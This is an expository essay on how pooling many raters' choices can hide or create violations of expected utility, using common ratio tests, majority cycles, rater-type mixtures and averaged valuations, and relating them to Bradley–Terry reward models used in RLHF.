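# Whether pooling many raters' choices hides or creates violations of expected utility

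## Expected utility, pooled choices and reward models

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a person chooses, or ought to choose, between options with uncertain outcomes. It holds that a person ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability, where an outcome's utility is a number representing how much that person wants it. The theory is about individual choosers, but much of the evidence about it comes from groups. An experimenter offers two gambles to a few hundred people and reports the percentage who took each. Companies that build AI systems also pool choices. They ask many raters which of two answers is better and use the combined judgments to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score.

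Pooled data of this kind, which don't track who made which choice, can violate expected utility even when every individual obeys it (apart from random error, where stated). This is called a created violation. Pooling can also produce a hidden violation, which individuals commit but which doesn't show up in the pooled data, so a group's choices can fit the theory even if nobody in the group obeys it. Which of the two happens depends on what the analyst pools, how noisy the choices are, and whether the same people answered every question.

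### The formula and its four axioms

If a gamble L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The utilities come from choices between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and finds Bangkok for sure exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. If they have utilities of 1 and 5, Bangkok's is 4, which describes the same preferences equally well. Because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, one person's utilities are not comparable with another's. Two travellers could make identical choices in every lottery even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes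 it less than the alternatives. Averaging utilities across people therefore requires a further assumption, which choices cannot supply.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences the formula can represent. They are the preferences that satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: faced with any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Liking an apple and a banana equally is allowed; having no view is not.
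- Transitivity: a person who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. Someone whose preferences ran in a circle would pay to trade her way round it and end up holding what she started with, minus the money.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some chance mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y for sure.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.

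*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with fruit. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana chooses between two coins with the same chance of heads. One gives her an apple on heads, the other gives her a banana on heads, and both give her chocolate on tails. Because tails gives her the same thing either way, she should pick the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads.

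Under the theorem, a person behaves as if maximising the expectation of some utility function if and only if they satisfy all four axioms. Experiments have challenged the independence axiom more than the others since the French economist Maurice Allais published two examples that were awkward for it in 1953.

### The common ratio pair

One of Allais's examples has become the standard test of independence. It uses four gambles, with y larger than x:

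- A pays x for sure.
- B pays y with probability p, and otherwise nothing.
- C pays x with probability r, and otherwise nothing.
- D pays y with probability rp, and otherwise nothing.

C and D offer the same prizes as A and B, but with each chance of winning multiplied by the same factor r, hence the name "common ratio". *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) gives the version that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous in 1979. In that version, A is $3,000 for sure, B is an 80% chance of $4,000, C is a 25% chance of $3,000 and D is a 20% chance of $4,000, so r is one quarter.

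Set the utility of winning nothing to zero. Then, for an expected-utility maximiser,

A is better than B ⇔ u(x) > p·u(y) ⇔ r·u(x) > rp·u(y) ⇔ C is better than D.

The middle step multiplies both sides by r, which preserves the inequality because r is positive. The derivation holds whatever the shape of u. Expected utility is therefore consistent with a cautious person choosing A and C or a bold person choosing B and D.

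The two remaining patterns both violate expected utility, unless the chooser is exactly indifferent. Choosing A and D is the common ratio effect, and choosing B and C is the reverse effect. The first pattern is intuitively appealing. The chooser would regret turning down a certain $3,000 and getting nothing, but with chances of 25% and 20%, they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize.

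Testing whether an individual violates expected utility requires both of that person's answers, because neither picking A nor picking D is a violation by itself. If an experimenter offers A and B to one group and C and D to another, the data contain only two percentages and don't show any one person's pair of choices. Any conclusion about expected utility then depends on an assumption about how those percentages relate to individuals.

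### Four meanings of "the group's preference"

When researchers write that a group prefers A to B, they may mean any of four things. The choice share is the fraction of the group that picks A. The majority choice is the option with a share above one half. The average valuation is the mean value people place on each gamble, usually measured by the certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. The fourth is the preference implied by a single utility function fitted to everyone's choices, with departures from it treated as random error.

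An example with three invented people is enough to distinguish these. Ann, Ben and Cleo all maximise expected utility without error, and face the $3,000 and $4,000 gambles. Ann's utility for m dollars is m, Ben's is the square root of m, and Cleo's is the fourth root, which makes her very cautious. The table gives their certainty equivalents.

| | A | B | C | D | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
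| Ann | $3,000 | $3,200.00 | $750.00 | $800.00 | B and D |
| Ben | $3,000 | $2,560.00 | $187.50 | $160.00 | A and C |
| Cleo | $3,000 | $1,638.40 | $11.72 | $6.40 | A and C |
| Average | $3,000 | $2,466.13 | $316.41 | $322.13 | |

Two thirds of the group choose A over B and two thirds choose C over D. The shares match, a property called linearity. The majority's choices of A and C are also consistent, although with three or more options majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter's ranking is transitive. On average, the three people value A at over $500 more than B, but D at almost $6 more than C. This is a common ratio effect, but none of the three shows it individually. The fitted utility function fails in a different way, which depends on the formula that reward models use.

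Published results also depend on how the effect is defined. Blavatskyy and colleagues re-examined 143 experimental designs in which the same people had faced both choices. In 85 of them (59%), significantly more people chose A and D than chose B and C. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) applied a majority criterion to the same designs and found the effect in 41%. Their criterion requires that A win at least half the choices in its pair and C at most half in its own, with at least one of the two shares not exactly half. They call this the strong test and a simple comparison of A's and C's shares the weak test.

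A share of two thirds can also have different causes. Echenique and Tserenjigmid separate two sources of randomness in choice data. Different people want different things, and the same person often answers differently when asked the same question twice. Pooled data look the same whether two thirds of a group always take A or every member takes A two times in three.

### How a reward model is trained

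Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, part of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this technique into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

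In a typical comparison, a rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks which is better, sometimes on a scale of five or eight points. Developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. The standard formula takes a list of triples, each containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The triples don't include the rater's identity, so the data are pooled in the strict sense.

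The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links these choices to scores. If responses i and j have scores rᵢ and rⱼ, the probability that a rater prefers i is

P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

The log-odds of preferring i equal i's score minus the other option's score. Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of 1.10 means i wins three times in four. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

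The reward model is usually a language model with its output stage changed to produce one number per response. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's current scores give to the rater's choice. Training makes small changes to the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. If many raters judge the same two responses and split 75 to 25, the loss on that pair is lowest when the more popular response scores 1.10 higher, whether the raters have firm but opposing preferences or all of them waver.

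Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out what happens next. The language model, now called the policy, writes responses and the reward model scores them. Training pushes the policy towards a higher value of

expected score − λ × (divergence from the starting model),

where the second term is a penalty that stops the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, does without a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula inside its loss. Rawat's judgement on both methods is that pooling many raters does not recover a neutral "human preference". It recovers one score, and the sampling scheme and the loss function help decide how that score weighs people who disagree.

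### The axioms that training takes for granted

A model that gives each response one number can only represent complete and transitive preferences, because numbers are ordered. Bradley–Terry also fixes the strength of preferences. If X beats Y at odds of 2 to 1 and Y beats Z at 3 to 1, X has to beat Z at 6 to 1. Real comparisons may not fit these constraints. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, traces cycles in human preferences to cases where different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, accuracy may decide one pair and tone the next. The reward model cannot represent such a cycle, so training produces the scores that fit least badly. Some researchers have dropped the score for this reason. Their method, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes it, treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the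 response that people would prefer.

Training imposes independence when it maximises the expected score. A policy that gives response X with probability p and Z otherwise has expected score p·r(X) + (1 − p)·r(Z), which is the expected-utility formula with scores in place of utilities. Replacing X with Y changes the total by p·(r(Y) − r(X)), and the sign of that change does not depend on p or Z. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a goal written as a reward function cannot express the attitudes to risk in Allais's examples. The divergence penalty does not have this form, so the full training objective departs from independence, but the penalty reflects distance from the starting model, not raters' attitudes to risk.

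Lambert writes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives designers "license", in theory, to build such functions. But the theorem covers a single agent's preferences, and its utilities come from that agent's choices between lotteries. Bangkok's 3/4, for example, came from a traveller weighing a sure thing against a gamble. The gaps between reward scores come from how often raters prefer one response to another, and this difference matters once a policy starts averaging the scores. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble gives even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

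Ann, Ben and Cleo choose A over B by two to one, so Bradley–Terry puts the expected utility of A above that of B by the logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Dividing the winning probabilities by four also divides this gap by four, to 0.17. The formula then predicts that 54% will choose C, but the actual share is still 67%. No single utility function with this error rule can fit both pairs, although all three people obey expected utility exactly.

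Ordinary comparison data cannot reveal a failure of independence, because raters compare one finished response with another and never a gamble between responses. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, make the same complaint about robotics, where the standard query shows two fixed trajectories although a real robot's action can end in many ways. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians and had artificial users compare actions with uncertain results. Some users maximised expected utility. Others gave rare events extra weight and, in the milder of two versions, counted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. A Bradley–Terry learner that assumed expected utility did best with the users who maximised it. With the risk-sensitive users, it chose clearly worse actions than a learner that allowed for their attitude to risk. Tung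 and colleagues suggest that the error came from treating caution as a difference in what the users valued. These results are preliminary. Each simulated user weighed risk consistently in its own way, so the error arose without any disagreement between raters.

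## What a group of consistent expected-utility maximisers preserves and what it breaks

Ann, Ben and Cleo chose A over B by two to one, and C over D by two to one. The share choosing A must equal the share choosing C in any group whose members all maximise expected utility without error, however much their preferences differ. But the group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when no member's preferences do.

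### Why the shares match

Cutting both winning probabilities by the same factor never changes an expected-utility maximiser's choice, so everyone who takes A also takes C, and everyone who takes B also takes D. If 65 people in 100 take A, the same 65 take C, so the two shares are equal.

The reasoning extends beyond the common ratio pair. C is a mixture that gives A with probability r and nothing otherwise, and D is the same mixture with B in place of A. For any gambles X, Y and Z, and any probability λ above zero, each person's expected utilities satisfy

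EU(λX + (1 − λ)Z) − EU(λY + (1 − λ)Z) = λ·[EU(X) − EU(Y)].

The third gamble cancels out of each rater's expected-utility difference, and multiplying that difference by λ doesn't change its sign. No rater's preference changes, so the share choosing each gamble stays the same, which is linearity in its general form.

Differences in taste therefore cannot produce a common ratio effect in choice shares. If 80% of a group choose A but only 35% of the same people choose C, at least 45% of the group must have chosen A and then D, whatever their tastes. Unless they were exactly indifferent, those people departed from expected utility, either deliberately or by mistake.

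### Random expected utility

Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, built a theory of choice shares around this property. They describe a population by a probability distribution over utility functions. For each choice, the model draws one function from the distribution and picks the gamble with the highest expected utility under it. The central theorem of *Random Expected Utility* is that a population of this kind can produce a set of choice shares if and only if the shares have four properties:

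- Linearity: mixing every option with the same gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the shares unchanged.
- Monotonicity: adding gambles to a menu never raises the share of a gamble that was already on it.
- Extremeness: nobody chooses a gamble that is only a mixture of others on the menu. Someone who prefers X to Y also prefers X to a coin toss between them.
- Mixture continuity: the shares don't jump as the proportions of a mixture change.

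Gul and Pesendorfer's *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (2006) gives counterexamples showing that none of the four conditions is redundant. They also observe that experimenters looking for failures of expected utility have concentrated on linearity. The common ratio test checks a case of linearity in which the third gamble is "nothing for sure". Echenique and Tserenjigmid conclude that even their weak test is fair under random expected utility, since the shares for A and C must be equal. The weak test is no longer guaranteed to be fair under the additive noise model, where one person with fixed tastes can break linearity.

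Lin (2020) points out in *Random Non-Expected Utility* that the distribution can also describe a single person whose tastes vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose two thirds of the utility functions in the distribution favour A and C, and the model draws a new one each time a person answers a question. The chance of choosing A and then D is 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9, and the chance of choosing B and then C is also 2/9. Both shares are still two thirds, but four people in nine have given a pair of answers that no fixed utility function allows. Matching shares therefore show only that violations in the two directions are equally common, not that there are none.

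Lin also shows that if the shares break any of the four properties, at least some members of the population are not expected-utility maximisers, but shares that satisfy all four may come from a population with no expected-utility maximisers at all. One of Lin's examples uses weighted utility theory, in which each prize carries a weight as well as a utility, so that independence fails. Lin spreads a population of such people evenly over a range of attitudes to risk. When three gambles are plotted as points in a diagram whose corners are the three possible prizes, the fraction of the population that picks a given gamble is ½(1 − α/180), where α is the angle in degrees at that gamble in the triangle the three gambles form. A population of expected-utility maximisers with evenly spread tastes produces exactly the same fractions.

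### Three gambles and a cycle

Linearity is the pooled counterpart of independence. Transitivity has no counterpart of the same strength, as three gambles are enough to show:

- S pays 40 for sure.
- M pays 100 with a probability of 45%, and otherwise nothing.
- R pays 1,000 with a probability of 4%, and otherwise nothing.

A population consists of three equal-sized groups, all with a utility of 0 for winning nothing. Their utilities for winning 40, 100 and 1,000 are 1, 2 and 20 in group 1; 1, 3 and 30 in group 2; and 1, 2 and 30 in group 3. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives the expected utilities.

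| | S | M | R | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | S, M, R |
| Group 2 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.20 | M, R, S |
| Group 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.20 | R, S, M |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer S to M, groups 1 and 2 prefer M to R, and groups 2 and 3 prefer R to S. Each majority is two thirds of the population, and together they form a cycle, which no utility function can represent. Every individual ranks the gambles consistently, so pooling created the violation.

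This is Condorcet's paradox of 1785, with gambles in place of candidates. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a reanalysis of psychology experiments on reasoning, cites the paradox as a classic demonstration of the risks of pooling answers from people who differ.

If we divide all the winning probabilities by ten, S becomes a 10% chance of 40, M a 4.5% chance of 100 and R a 0.4% chance of 1,000. Every expected utility falls to a tenth, so nobody's ranking changes and each majority is still two thirds. The population passes a common ratio test on any of the three pairs, but its majorities are cyclic both before and after the change. An experimenter who ran only common ratio tests would not discover the cycle.

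Pooling preserves linearity because linearity is an equation between shares. One person's share for an option is either 0 or 1, and if the equation holds for each person, it also holds for the average. Transitivity is a conditional rule. If S beats M and M beats R, then S must beat R. A group can break a rule of this form even when every member obeys it, because the majority that prefers S to M may not be the same people as the majority that prefers M to R.

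Pooling preserves part of transitivity. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with either one or two of the statements "S beats M", "M beats R" and "R beats S", because agreeing with all three would be a cycle and agreeing with none would be the reverse cycle. The shares of people who agree with each statement add up to the average number of statements a person agrees with, so their sum must lie between 1 and 2. In the example, it is exactly 2. With three options, the majorities in a cycle therefore cannot all exceed two thirds, because their sum would exceed 2.

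### When the median person decides

Group 1 is more risk-averse than group 3. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, give the standard definition. One person is less risk-averse than another if, whenever the first finds a sure outcome at least as good as a gamble, the second does too. In 1964, John Pratt showed that this definition is equivalent to a test on utility functions. Going up the list of prizes, the more cautious person's gains in utility must never grow relative to the bolder person's.

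Over the steps from 0 to 40, 40 to 100 and 100 to 1,000, utility rises by 1, 1 and 18 for group 1, by 1, 2 and 27 for group 2, and by 1, 1 and 28 for group 3. Dividing group 1's gains by group 3's gives 1, 1 and 0.64. These ratios never increase, so group 1 is more cautious than group 3. Dividing group 1's gains by group 2's gives 1, 0.5 and 0.67. These ratios fall and then rise, so neither group 1 nor group 2 is more cautious throughout.

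This happens because group 2 is bold about small prizes and careful about large ones. Group 1 gives up a sure 40 for a chance of 100 only if that chance exceeds 50%, while group 2 needs only a little over 33%. When the choice is between a sure 100 and a gamble that pays either 1,000 or 40, group 2 is the more cautious one. It needs the chance of 1,000 to exceed 6.9%, while group 1 needs it to exceed only 5.3%. Group 2 also cannot be ranked against group 3, so it cannot be placed in an order from cautious to bold.

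When everyone does have a place in such a line, gambles like S, M and R cannot produce a majority cycle. In any pair of them, one gamble offers the better chance of the smaller prize, and the curves showing each gamble's chance of winning no more than a given amount cross once. *Playing it Safe* (2023) credits several authors, the earliest writing in 1963, with a result that links such crossings to risk aversion. It implies that if one person prefers the safer of two such gambles, everyone more risk-averse does too. The people who choose the safer gamble therefore form an unbroken stretch at the cautious end of the line.

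Suppose an odd number of people are lined up from most to least cautious. If the middle person chooses the safer of two gambles, so does everyone more cautious, and together they form a majority. If she chooses the riskier one, everyone bolder does too, which again makes a majority. The majority's ranking is therefore the same as hers, which is transitive. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of voting theory, states the general result for any voters who line up in this way. *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* (2015) credits Rothstein (1991) with showing that such a "representative voter" always exists.

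Ann, Ben and Cleo can be ordered by how sharply their utility functions bend, with Ann's bending least and Cleo's most. Ben, in the middle, has expected utilities of about 6.3, 4.5 and 1.3 for S, M and R, so he ranks the gambles in that order, as the majority does. In a group like this, majority choices between such gambles look like those of a single expected-utility maximiser, even after common ratio changes.

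Many statistical models assume this arrangement. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023), which estimates people's attitudes to risk, gives each expected-utility maximiser a single coefficient of risk aversion. If one person prefers the safer option, everyone with a higher coefficient does too. An analyst who fits such a model to gambles like S, M and R has therefore ruled out a majority cycle before looking at the data. With more complicated gambles, whose curves cross several times, greater risk aversion need not always favour the same option, so the argument from the middle person no longer applies.

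### Which patterns differences between people can explain

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, works back from the pooled shares to the people who might have produced them. Si calls a set of shares collectively rationalizable by a model of individual choice if it is a weighted average of choice patterns that each fit that model. Each pattern's weight is the proportion of people who choose that way. The definition requires no assumption about how many types of people there are or what they like.

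Si looks most closely at a model of individual choice in which each option has a position on one scale, and the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their two positions. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If a person who fits this model picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, they must pick X over Z at least as often as they make either of those choices. Researchers often test this prediction on pooled choice shares, as if one typical person had made all the choices. When it fails, they may conclude that some options are harder to compare than others. Si objects that differences between people can cause the same failure.

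A snack experiment that Clithero published in 2018 provides an example. KitKat beat M&M's with a share of 0.84, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks with 0.58, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks with only 0.61. On a single scale the last figure should have been at least 0.84. Si produces a population that explains all three:

- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then Fruit Snacks.
- 23% rank Fruit Snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
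- 16% rank Fruit Snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3% rank KitKat first, then Fruit Snacks, then M&M's.

Adding up the types that prefer KitKat to M&M's gives 58 + 23 + 3 = 84%, and the other two shares are calculated the same way. Nobody in this population finds any comparison difficult. They disagree about whether chocolate is better than fruit, but most agree about which chocolate is better.

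For three options, Si's test requires that the shares preferring each option to the next around the circle sum to between 1 and 2. The snacks pass, with 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81, where 0.39 is the share preferring Fruit Snacks to KitKat. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* states an equivalent condition for mixtures of consistent rankings. Applied to every set of three, it is a complete test for up to five options. The paper also notes that shares can pass this test and still contain a majority cycle, or fail it without containing one. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), many theorists treat choices from models that draw a ranking at random as those of a rational individual, but these choices may fail even the weakest version of transitivity.

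Some patterns do fail Si's test. Suppose A beats B with a share of 0.9, B beats C with 0.9, but A beats C with only 0.6, so C's share against A is 0.4. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. At most 10% of people prefer B to A and at most 10% prefer C to B, so at least 80% rank A above B and B above C. If their rankings are consistent, at least 80% must prefer A to C, but only 60% do. Si shows that the group still couldn't produce this pattern if individuals chose randomly, with probabilities set by one scale. A single person who finds A and C unusually hard to compare could produce it, because difficulty makes choices more evenly split.

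Differences between people easily explain the cycle over S, M and R, but difficulty alone cannot, because a difficult comparison may bring a preference close to an even split without reversing it.

Si applied the method to two existing experiments. In Clithero's, 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. When Si treated the group's choice shares as one person's, 41.8% of the 680 possible sets of three snacks broke the single-scale prediction, as did 99% of the sets of five. Of the sets of three, 4% contained a majority cycle or otherwise failed the weakest form of transitivity. Si found that a mixture of consistent people could account for every set of three, four or five.

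In the other experiment, published by Prashnani and colleagues in 2018, raters chose which of two distorted pictures looked more like an original. They gave 192,000 answers, 40 for each of 4,800 pairs. The original analysis gave each picture a single score, using the same formula as Bradley–Terry. About 30% of the sets of three pictures violated the single-scale prediction, but only 0.1% fell outside what a mixed population could produce. For sets of five, the figures were 93% and 0.7%. Si also searched half of the answers for sets that a mixture could not explain, then tested those sets on the other half. The test rejected the mixture explanation for one set of three, 13 sets of four and 66 sets of five, out of tens of thousands of each size.

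A mixture of types fits the data better than models of difficult comparisons do, even though it is less flexible. Si calculated how much of the space of possible shares each explanation allows. For five options, mixtures of types cover 4.8% of the space, and the least restrictive model of difficult comparisons covers 11.7%.

A good fit still doesn't prove that these differences are the cause. For the snacks there is direct evidence, because Clithero also asked each person ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. Nine people always ranked Fruit Snacks above the bar and the bar above M&M's, while six always gave the opposite order. The public picture data don't identify individuals, so this check isn't possible for them. The pooled shares can't replace this check, because Si proves that, with up to six options, a mixture of people who never waver can produce the same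 shares as a mixture of people who do.

### Ties and changes of panel

The proof that A's and C's shares are equal assumes that people choose without error, that they break ties the same way in both questions, and that the same population answers both.

Ties can shift a group's choice shares even when every member maximises expected utility. Ann's utility for money is the money itself, so she is indifferent between S, a sure 40, and R, a 4% chance of 1,000. Ben and Cleo prefer S. Suppose Ann chooses S over R, but chooses the riskier gamble when both gambles' probabilities of winning are cut tenfold. The share choosing the safer gamble falls from 100% to 67%, although expected utility permits every choice. The change cannot be larger than the fraction of people who are indifferent, so it matters only when ties are common.

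Gul and Pesendorfer break ties with a second utility function, which decides whenever the first has no unique favourite. They prove that any such rule preserves linearity, because the second function also ranks the mixed gambles as it ranks the originals. Different tie-breaking rules can still produce different shares from the same population, so an experimenter who changes the default answer between questions might shift the shares without changing anyone's preferences.

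A change in who answers can distort the results much more. Suppose half of a population is cautious and chooses A and C, while the other half is bold and chooses B and D. A researcher puts the first question to a panel that happens to be 70% cautious and the second to a panel that is 40% cautious, so 70% choose A and 40% choose C. These results fail the weak test, and they also fail the strong test because the majority switches from A to D. Nobody in either panel would show a common ratio effect if asked both questions, yet the combined results look like a textbook case. If the panels swap questions, the shares become 40% for A and 70% for C, which is the reverse effect.

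Putting each question to a different group can also push a cycle beyond the limit of two thirds. Suppose group 1 unanimously chooses S over M, group 2 M over R, and group 3 R over S. The three shares sum to 3, whereas the sum could not exceed 2 if one population of consistent people answered all three questions. The pattern of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 could also arise this way if a different crowd answered the last question. When shares fail Si's test, an analyst therefore has to rule out a change of panel before attributing the failure to the difficulty of the comparison.

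Si's statistical test assumes that people's tastes are unrelated to the questions they receive. Random assignment ensures this in an experiment, but the assumption may fail outside the laboratory. Si gives the example of price-sensitive shoppers who seek out discount stores and so face the choices offered there more often than other people do.

Random assignment makes the panels alike on average but not in every draw. If the population is half cautious and half bold, and each question goes to 200 people chosen at random, the shares choosing A and C will differ by chance by 10 percentage points or more about 5% of the time. With only 20 people per question, they will differ by 30 points or more about 8% of the time. Larger panels reduce this error, but they don't correct for a recruitment method that attracts different people to different questions.

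Psychologists and marketing researchers often use separate groups so that one answer cannot influence the next. Hutchinson, Kamakura and Lynch (2000), in *Unobserved Heterogeneity as an Alternative Explanation for "Reversal" Effects in Behavioral Research*, warn that even properly randomised experiments of this kind can show a pattern that holds for few individuals or none. One example is the crossover interaction, in which a treatment has opposite effects in two conditions.

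In an invented example, a detailed advertisement affects two halves of a group of shoppers differently. In one half, it raises each shopper's rating of cameras by 4 points and doesn't affect their rating of perfume. In the other half, it doesn't affect ratings of cameras but lowers each shopper's rating of perfume by 4 points. On average, ratings rise by 2 points for cameras and fall by 2 points for perfume. The pooled data show a reversal, but no shopper reacts in opposite directions to the two products.

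Random assignment protects the common ratio test from this problem. Cutting the probabilities has no effect on an exact expected-utility maximiser's choice, so the average effect across a panel of such people is zero, whatever the mixture. In the advertising example, the individual effects are real and differ from person to person, so averaging can combine them into a new pattern. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend testing for this with diagnostic checks and latent class modelling, a statistical method for finding hidden segments of people who respond differently.

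## How averaging valuations creates violations of independence

A choice share counts each person once, however strongly they feel. Some experimenters instead ask each person what a gamble is worth to them and average the answers. Linearity holds for the choice shares of consistent expected-utility maximisers, but it doesn't carry over to these averages. The averages can violate independence even when no member of the group does, and for one widely used family of utility functions the violation is always in the direction of the common ratio effect.

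The main example needs only two people, both invented. Ben, from the earlier example, is cautious because his utility for money is the square root of the amount. Dan's utility is the square of the amount, so he likes risk. The calculations and proofs about them are original, not from a published study.

### An average that seems to distort probabilities

Ben and Dan each value a chance p of winning 100. Ben's certainty equivalent c satisfies √c = 10p, so c = 100p². Dan's satisfies c² = 10,000p, so c = 100√p.

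| Chance of 100 | Ben | Dan | Average | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 31.62 | 16.31 | 10 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 50.00 | 28.13 | 25 |
| 50% | 25.00 | 70.71 | 47.86 | 50 |
| 90% | 81.00 | 94.87 | 87.93 | 90 |

If an analyst reads the averages as the valuations of one person with linear utility, that person seems to treat a 10% chance as if it were 16%, and a 90% chance as if it were 88%. The person seems to overvalue low chances and undervalue high ones, with the switch at about 38%.

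This pattern resembles the one in cumulative prospect theory (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), in which people replace probabilities with decision weights that are too high for small chances and too low for large ones. The weights form an inverse S on a graph. With Tversky and Kahneman's typical parameter estimate, the formula gives weights of 0.19, 0.29, 0.42 and 0.71 for the four chances in the table. Ben and Dan's averages imply 0.16, 0.28, 0.48 and 0.88. Averaging these two people therefore reproduces most of the overweighting of small chances but little of the underweighting of large ones.

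The averages bend because Ben and Dan don't contribute equally to them. Dan's valuation makes up 54% of the total at a 90% chance, but 97% at a 10% chance, where Ben's valuation is close to zero. The average for a long shot is therefore roughly half of what Dan, who likes long shots, would pay.

The result also depends on the analyst's assumption that utility is linear. All four gambles have the same prize, so one expected-utility maximiser could have valuations equal to every average in the table. If winning 100 has a utility of 1, this person needs a utility of 0.1 for 16.31, 0.25 for 28.13, 0.5 for 47.86 and 0.9 for 87.93. Such a utility function exists for the whole range of probabilities because the average rises steadily with p. This person likes risk for amounts below about 28 and dislikes it above. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *Supplement to "On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative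 Prospect Theory"*, note that experiments designed to measure prospect theory's parameters generally ask for certainty equivalents of gambles with two outcomes. If the prize never changes, an analyst cannot use such data to distinguish distorted probabilities from a curved utility function.

### A test that curvature cannot rescue

The average value of a 50% chance of 100 is 47.86. A single expected-utility maximiser with that valuation would be indifferent between the gamble and a sure 47.86. By independence, they would still be indifferent if each option came with a 50% chance of getting nothing instead. They would therefore value a 25% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 47.86 equally, whatever the shape of their utility function.

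Ben values a 50% chance of 47.86 at 11.96 and Dan values it at 33.84, an average of 22.90. On average, they value a 25% chance of 100 at 28.13. The two averages should be equal but differ by more than 5, so no utility function can fit these averages.

This becomes a common ratio effect if the sure amount is slightly above 47.86. Let A be 50 for sure, B a 50% chance of 100, C a 50% chance of 50, and D a 25% chance of 100.

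| | A | B | C | D | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 50 | 25.00 | 12.50 | 6.25 | A and C |
| Dan | 50 | 70.71 | 35.36 | 50.00 | B and D |
| Average | 50 | 47.86 | 23.93 | 28.13 | A and D |

This is a created violation. Ann, Ben and Cleo's averages, which put D almost $6 above C, had the same cause.

### Why the discrepancy favours the riskier gamble

Ben and Dan both have power utilities, meaning each person's utility for an amount is that amount raised to a positive exponent. Let k be 1 divided by a person's exponent, so k is 2 for Ben and ½ for Dan. A person with a power utility values a chance p of winning x at x·pᵏ.

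For one person, multiplying the probability p by q multiplies the valuation by qᵏ, because (pq)ᵏ = pᵏ·qᵏ, so independence holds. For a group, write M(p) for the mean of pᵏ across its members. The average valuation of a chance p of 100 is 100·M(p). If everyone is then offered a chance q of that average amount, the average valuation is 100·M(p)·M(q), while a chance pq of 100 has an average valuation of 100·M(pq). Independence requires these two averages to be equal, but the mean of a product generally differs from the product of the means.

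To find the direction of the gap, take any two members of the group, i and j. Then

(pᵏⁱ − pᵏʲ)·(qᵏⁱ − qᵏʲ) ≥ 0,

where ki and kj are their values of k. Since p and q are below 1, both powers fall as k rises. Whichever member has the higher k has the lower value in both brackets, so the brackets have the same sign. Multiplying out and averaging over all pairs of members gives

2·[M(pq) − M(p)·M(q)] ≥ 0.

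The riskier gamble's average is therefore at least as high as independence allows, and strictly higher unless everyone has the same k.

The inequality also rules out the reverse effect for power utilities. In the general common ratio pair, with prizes x and y and a common factor r, if B has a higher average valuation than A, then y·M(p) > x. Then y·M(rp) ≥ y·M(p)·M(r) > x·M(r), so D also has a higher average valuation than C.

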